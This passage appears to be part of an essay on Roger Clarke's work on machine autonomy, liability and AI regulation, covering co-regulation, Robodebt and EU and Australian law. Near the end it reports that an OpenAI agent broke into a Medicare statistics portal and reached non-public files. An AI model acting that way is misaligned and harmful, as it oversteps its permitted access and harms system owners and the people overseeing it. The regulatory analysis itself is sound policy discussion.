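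The right level depends on the task. A signal between Earth and Mars takes about twenty minutes, so a driver on Earth cannot steer a Mars rover effectively. One machine can also have several levels at once. In his 2019 article, Clarke described aircraft that keep themselves upright without the pilot noticing, and may also hold a course or avoid collisions. However, Nawaz (2024), in *Regulating Autonomy in Civilian Drones*, found that European Union rules treated a drone as either fully autonomous or not autonomous at all.

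For decisions that he reserved for people, Clarke said designers must avoid AI that cannot give reasons for its output, limit it to analysing options at level 1, or give its results to sceptical decision-makers backed by safeguards and by checks on those safeguards. The last option is the hardest to carry out because, as Clarke noted in his 2014 article, people often adopt a machine's answer with little reflection. A system classed as level 3 can operate at a much higher level in practice if the person in charge approves everything it recommends.

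Clarke applied the same thinking to physical work in January 2026. In *How to Avoid a 'Robot Apocalypse'* (Clarke, 2026), he recommended "cobots", robots designed to collaborate with people, for jobs such as custom repairs, where part of the work falls outside the machine's specification. He wrote "Robots are out; cobots are in" in an opinion piece for Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine.

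This is what Clarke would like to happen, but his own figures show that it is far off. The robotics industry counts about four million installed robots. Most work largely autonomously, and only a small percentage are collaborative robots (cobots). That need not worry him much, because he accepts autonomy in controlled places such as factories. His case for collaboration is stronger for homes, hospitals and public roads, where machines meet situations their designers did not foresee.

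### How recent AI results affect the division of labour

Clarke's 2026 articles are sceptical about large language models, but not about all AI. In Information Age he wrote that rule-based expert systems and several kinds of pattern recognition are useful and that people can manage them. He called natural language generation "a standout performer".

But Clarke argued that neural networks, including language models, work from obscure correlations and contain no theory of the world. Without a theory, he wrote, systematic reasoning is impossible, and without a rationale no reviewer or court can assign accountability. He added that the models' smooth answers make even experienced professionals less critical. He had told designers to avoid this false authority in 1994, and the warning is if anything more important for a machine that writes fluently on any subject.

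AI results had already made his claim about reasoning out of date. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, with full written proofs, which was enough for a gold medal. Such systems can reason systematically, whether or not they contain a theory in Clarke's sense. The "hard AI winter" that Clarke predicted in 2023 has not arrived either.

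These results also narrow his complaint that AI gives no rationale. Nobody can fully trace how a neural network arrived at a proof, but the proof contains the reasons for its conclusion, and a competent reader or a proof-checking program can test every step. Similarly, Clarke accepts that people can readily explain a decision made by a conventional step-by-step program. If a language model writes such a program for a lender, the lender can inspect it and explain each refusal. The complaint still applies when the model itself refuses the loan, because any reasons it gives may not be what produced the answer.

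Such results weaken Clarke's first reason for keeping people in charge, at least where somebody can check the answer. His definition of a structured decision required a known procedure for reaching the answer. Olympiad problems have no such procedure, but a mathematician can check the machine's proof.

A designer following Clarke's method today would therefore do better to ask whether anyone can check the answer than whether a procedure for finding it exists. When nobody can check it, as when a court chooses a sentence, it is also hard to show that a machine makes fewer mistakes than a person, so Clarke's first reason remains stronger in such cases. His 1994 statement that the boundary was provisional has proved more accurate than his later judgments of what AI could do.

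None of this affects Clarke's second reason, since a defendant may still want a human judge however well a model writes software. But nobody minds whether a peer or a machine finds the fault in a pump, so that reason applies only when somebody is being judged, which covers fewer cases than Clarke needed.

Complementary intelligence also becomes a less useful guide as machines improve. If machines come to do most intellectual work better than people, then people will do most of it comparatively poorly, and under Clarke's first characteristic, that work would go to the machines. The case for human control would then have to rest on conflicts of values and on people's wish to be judged by someone who can be held accountable for the decision.

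## What Clarke asked of professions and lawmakers, from 1994 to 2026

Following Clarke's advice takes time and money, and a designer's employer can refuse to pay for it. In the last pages of Part 2, Clarke turned to auditors, professional societies and legislators, who have some power over employers.

### The 1994 proposals

Clarke thought robotic systems, with or without built-in rules, endangered both people and property. He asked for controls to confirm that any built-in rules were working at all times and that engineers were following the guidelines for design, testing, use and maintenance. He also asked for second-order controls to audit those controls.

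Asimov's 1961 story "The Machine That Won the War", which Clarke had retold in Part 1, suggests why. A military computer lacks good data because of enemy action, and its processing is unreliable because experienced maintenance staff are scarce. The managers responsible for keeping it reliable know this, but nobody checks their work. Each hides the problem to protect morale and adjusts the data or the processing by intuition. The executive director doesn't know about the adjustments, but he distrusts the output and mostly uses his own judgment.

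Auditors can fail too, so second-order controls still have the problem Clarke had found with the Meta-Law, that every controller needs another to watch it. But they put the check outside the machine, where other people can question it.

For large systems, Clarke pointed to a procedure common in major industrial projects, in which an organisation commits itself only after independent assessors have published an environmental or social impact statement and the public has discussed it. He expected organisations to see this as interventionism. He did not say how large a system had to be, or who could stop a project after a bad assessment.

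He also wanted professional societies to re-examine their codes of ethics, and named the IEEE Computer Society, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the British and Australian computer societies. Such codes mostly record standards that members already hold informally. Clarke thought they did not yet account for machines that act on the world, or for how poorly existing management and law handled the risks. He expected the professions to develop standards first and legislatures to work out enforcement later.

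These proposals take up only a few paragraphs and do not form a theory of regulation. Clarke did not explain what should happen to a company that ignores a code, or when a country needs a statute rather than a voluntary standard.

### Who answers for the harm

Clarke's most definite request to lawmakers was to settle in advance who is liable for harm, because people take more care when they know they will have to pay. A court may still have to decide how much a victim receives.

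In most of Asimov's stories, there is one obvious party to sue if a robot breaks the laws, because the manufacturer designed the brain, put the laws in it and still owns the robot while a customer is using it. A real robot may combine the work of several firms, and its buyer may have changed the settings. Each can blame the others, and the victim has to work out who is responsible, usually without seeing the software. Clarke complained of "enormous uncertainties", gaps in protection, high costs and long delays. He left each country to divide the risks according to its own approach to product liability, but warned that unclear law could both leave injured people without compensation and drain the industry's resources through litigation.

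Ownership determines who the defendant is, but not what the defendant is liable for. Clarke wrote only about harm from robots that fail to comply with the laws, and in the poisoned milk case both robots complied. A manufacturer liable only for violations would owe the victim's family nothing, while one liable for any harm in which its robots take part would have to pay for a murder that somebody else planned.

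Murphy and Woods wrote a 2009 version of the First Law that binds whoever deploys a robot. They pointed out that existing law treats a robot as a product, so its owner or manufacturer is responsible for what it does. Their third law allows a robot enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly. They also wanted robots to carry recorders, like the black boxes in aircraft, so that investigators could trace what happened.

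The European Parliament reached a similar view in February 2017 in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution asking the European Commission to propose legislation. The resolution declared that Asimov's Laws must be regarded as "directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots", because the laws cannot be converted into machine code. Clarke had also turned the laws into guidance for people, but his reasons hold up better now that language models can be given the laws in plain English.

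The European Parliament passed the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to its own summary, but the resolution did not change the law. Members worried that the existing rules required a victim to prove the damage, a defect and the link between them, even though a robot that learns from its own experience may do things nobody designed it to do. They asked the Commission to choose between two approaches. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only the damage and that the robot's harmful functioning caused it. Under a "risk management" approach, liability falls on whoever was best placed to reduce the risk. Members also suggested compulsory insurance, as for cars, with a fund for uninsured cases.

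Several of their other requests match Clarke's. They proposed a code of conduct for robotics engineers and wanted robots to complement people rather than replace them. They also asked that it always be possible to give the reasons for any AI-assisted decision that substantially affects someone's life.

But the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. A robot has only the money that people set aside for it, so a manufacturer that could shift its liability to the robot would have less reason to be careful. Members did accept that, for the time being, a human had to be responsible.

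### From natural controls to statute

Clarke (2019) supplied the missing theory in *Regulatory Alternatives for AI*, twenty-five years after the original article. He defined regulation as "the exercise of control over the behaviours of entities", which covers accidental as well as deliberate controls. He arranged its forms in a hierarchy from least to most formal.

| Form of regulation | What controls behaviour | Clarke's view of it for AI |
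|---|---|---|
| Natural controls | Costs, competitors, customers, bad publicity | Helpful but insufficient |
| Infrastructural regulation | Features designed into the technology | Useful for some safety features, futile for values |
| Organisational self-regulation | A company's own code or charter | Almost always ineffectual |
| Industry self-regulation | Codes and seals that companies agree among themselves | Rarely effective |
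| Meta-regulation | A law that relies on an industry to regulate itself | Good examples very hard to find |
| Co-regulation | A statute, plus an enforceable code that all affected groups negotiate | The best option |
| Formal regulation | Statutes and the agencies that enforce them | Suitable for a few outright bans |

Clarke thought that anyone who proposes a new rule should first explain what is wrong with the natural controls and how the rule would help. He thought rules for AI met this test because buyers naively accepted what promoters told them, and people had no effective appeal against automated decisions on credit and welfare. He also argued that if AI will change society as much as its promoters predict, governments should act before companies deploy it.

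Boeing's 737 MAX had a stall-prevention feature that pilots could not in practice override, and airlines had to stop flying the plane after two crashes and more than 300 deaths. Clarke used this as one of his examples of a natural control, treating it as the effect of a damaged reputation. But the source he cites is an emergency order from the US aviation regulator, and the case better shows how late a control can come.

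The classic infrastructural control is the governor that limits a steam engine's speed, which engineers first added to existing engines and later built into new ones. Clarke put "laws of robotics" in this category and wrote that Asimov's fiction had "comprehensively demonstrated the futility of the idea", which is stronger wording than he used in 1994. He now argued that nobody has a means of encoding human values in a machine, representing the different values of the people it affects, or settling conflicts between those values.

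The claim about encoding is too strong today, since the ASIMOV Benchmark showed that written rules measurably change how a language model judges an instruction. The point about conflict holds up better, because a company can write a hospital's priorities into a robot, but the patients may not share them.

Infrastructural regulation suits features that few people would oppose, such as collision detection. Yet Clarke complained that moderately expensive drones lacked collision detection and a backup communication channel. A manufacturer that can sell drones without these features has little reason to pay for them, so some other form of regulation has to require them.

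### Why Clarke distrusted self-regulation

Clarke did not expect companies to supply that pressure themselves. The law requires directors to put the corporation's interests ahead of all others, so he found it unsurprising that a company's own code rarely protects anybody else. Industry codes are also weak because the worst suppliers ignore them, and responsible firms then lose business and reduce their own commitment. Yet these codes make the industry look regulated and help it hold off real regulation.

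He was almost as disappointed in the professional societies that he had asked in 1994 to take the lead. He accepted that they may balance public needs against self-interest rather better than industry associations do, but they have much less influence. He called the ACM's and IEEE's recent efforts "underwhelming" because the ACM relied on weak words such as "should" and the IEEE's long text was vague. In 2016 the IEEE had also announced a standard for dealing with ethical concerns during system design, but three years later it had published nothing. It published the standard in 2021.

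Clarke did not trust parliaments to write detailed rules for AI either, because powerful interests influence legislation out of public view and statutes are slow to change. He expected most attempts either to collapse or to produce laws that were "at the same time onerous and ineffective". He made an exception for simple prohibitions, such as a ban on fully autonomous passenger flights.

### How co-regulation would work

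Clarke's solution was to have parliament set the principles and penalties and leave the details to the people affected. His scheme has five elements:

1. A minister or independent commission has power to approve codes that meet requirements and principles laid down in the statute. Negotiated codes take priority, but the authority can impose one if negotiations fail.
2. One or more institutions bring together all the affected groups, above all the people the scheme is meant to protect, to negotiate the codes and keep them up to date.
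3. Those institutions have enough money and staff to do the work.
4. A regulator can investigate on its own initiative or after a complaint, impose penalties and prosecute.
5. The regulator has a duty to use these powers.

Suppose a parliament passed such a law for robots in public places, with the principle that anyone a robot injures must be able to find out why. Manufacturers, hospitals, nurses' unions and patient groups would turn that principle into a code, perhaps requiring every delivery robot to record its movements. Once the commission had approved the code, the regulator could inspect hospitals and fine any that kept no records. When the technology changed, the groups could amend the code without going back to parliament.

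Clarke thought AI as a whole was too diffuse to regulate well under a single code. He preferred separate rules for different technologies, starting with robots that move around in public and machine-learning techniques such as neural networks. The duties would fall on the organisations that research, develop, distribute or use the technology.

Clarke admitted that effective examples of co-regulation are "not easy to find". Weaker groups tend to lose out in the negotiations, and regulators often fail to enforce the result. He thought Australia's enforceable codes for broadcasting, telecommunications and banking gave only "a veneer of regulation".

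This is a serious problem for his proposal. Clarke rejected meta-regulation partly because good examples were so scarce, but he preferred co-regulation despite its similar record because he thought a properly designed scheme could work. His scheme also depends on the parliaments he distrusted to pass the framework, fund it and resist the same powerful interests. At least they would not have to master the technical details under co-regulation, and the regulator's duty to act addresses one known cause of failure. Whether that would be enough is an empirical question, and Clarke's examples so far count against it.

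### Robodebt and the need for reasons

Rules about responsibility are of little use to people who cannot find out how an organisation reached its decision about them. *Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2023) examined an Australian scheme that automatically accused welfare recipients of having been overpaid. The government launched it in 2016 to save staff time and recover overpayments.

Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office usually supplied a total for a much longer period, often a full year. The system divided a year's total into twenty-six equal parts. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging assigns this person $1,000 in every fortnight, even those without work, so the benefits look like an overpayment. The method works only if earnings are steady,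 and officials knew that just 2% to 6% of people on the two main payments had steady earnings.

Recipients had to disprove the figure with documents that could be seven years old, sometimes from employers that had closed. The early letters did not include a phone number. Before the scheme, the agency sent about 20,000 notices a year. Under the scheme, it sent that many a week. It raised debts against 433,000 people. The government later repaid 746 million Australian dollars to about 381,000 of them and wrote off 1.75 billion dollars in debts.

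The calculation was simple enough for an official to explain in two sentences. But recipients had trouble getting intelligible figures for their supposed debts, and many could not get through to anyone by phone. People who do not know that a debt comes from averaging cannot point out that averaging is the mistake. The agency also avoided test cases in the Federal Court. When two cases finally got there, the court stated clearly that the method was illegal. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law would not support it.

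Accountability therefore requires a decision that can be explained, someone who must explain it, and someone independent who can act on the explanation. A neural network would have made things worse, because even a willing official might have been unable to reconstruct how it reached a decision. Clarke and colleagues concluded that the case casts considerable doubt on automating any decision that may seriously harm people "without explanation, and without recourse".

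Robodebt also shows how second-order controls can fail when the agency they oversee can influence or disregard them. Australia's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, examined the scheme in 2017. A Royal Commission later found that senior officials had tried to mislead him and that his office had let the agency influence the report. The agency then used that report to defend the scheme. It also ignored at least ten tribunal decisions against it.

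Australia has since reformed its oversight of automated decisions. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argued that the changes protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of schemes like Robodebt.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, meets much of Clarke's request that liability be assigned in advance. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product, so a developer that supplied only code can still be liable. The victim does not have to prove carelessness. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the harm, a court must presume that point once the victim shows that it is likely. Victims can claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely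 financial loss, so the directive would not have helped someone with a false welfare debt.

The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, deals more with Clarke's wish to keep people in charge. Developers of "high-risk" systems, including those that help public bodies decide who gets benefits, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use most such systems. This assessment is close to an impact statement, but it does not require the public discussion that Clarke described. People can also ask for an explanation of certain decisions. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, in most cases until December 2027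 at the latest.

The Act might not have stopped Robodebt even if it had applied in Australia. It generally excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and dividing a sum by twenty-six is such a rule. Clarke's broad definition of a robotic system, which can seem overstretched, helps here because it focuses attention on what a system does to people rather than how sophisticated it is.

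Australia's latest plans respond to a more capable machine. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent accessed public and non-public files, but investigators did not believe it had reached personal information. The government did not hear about the breach until September. White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's strategy chief then apologised to members of parliament and described new internal measures. In Clarke's hierarchy, those measures are organisational self-regulation.

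On 10 November the government went further, announcing a new regulator and mandatory standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and report incidents rapidly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Independent evaluation would be a second-order control, because outsiders would check models the companies had already tested. White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the plans also include risk assessments and continuing disclosure of safety frameworks. These assessments and disclosures would partly serve as impact statements, but they would cover a company's models rather than particular uses of them.

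The government also accepted a recommendation to consider changes to criminal law. One suggestion, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), is a "failure to prevent" offence that would apply when a model causes harm and the company that developed it did not take reasonable steps to stop the harm. This would assign responsibility in advance, as Clarke wanted, although a criminal penalty does not by itself compensate anyone. The present law is less clear. When reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, the prime minister did not answer directly.

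None of these proposals is in force yet, and they are closer to formal regulation than to co-regulation. Companies would owe the proposed duties to the government, whereas Clarke wanted patients and other affected people to help write the rules. The new standards would apply to companies that develop the most advanced models, so a welfare agency using simple software would not be covered.

The Australian Computer Society, one of the bodies whose codes Clarke had wanted revised, asked the government to set clear capability requirements for the people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked where those people were in the plan.
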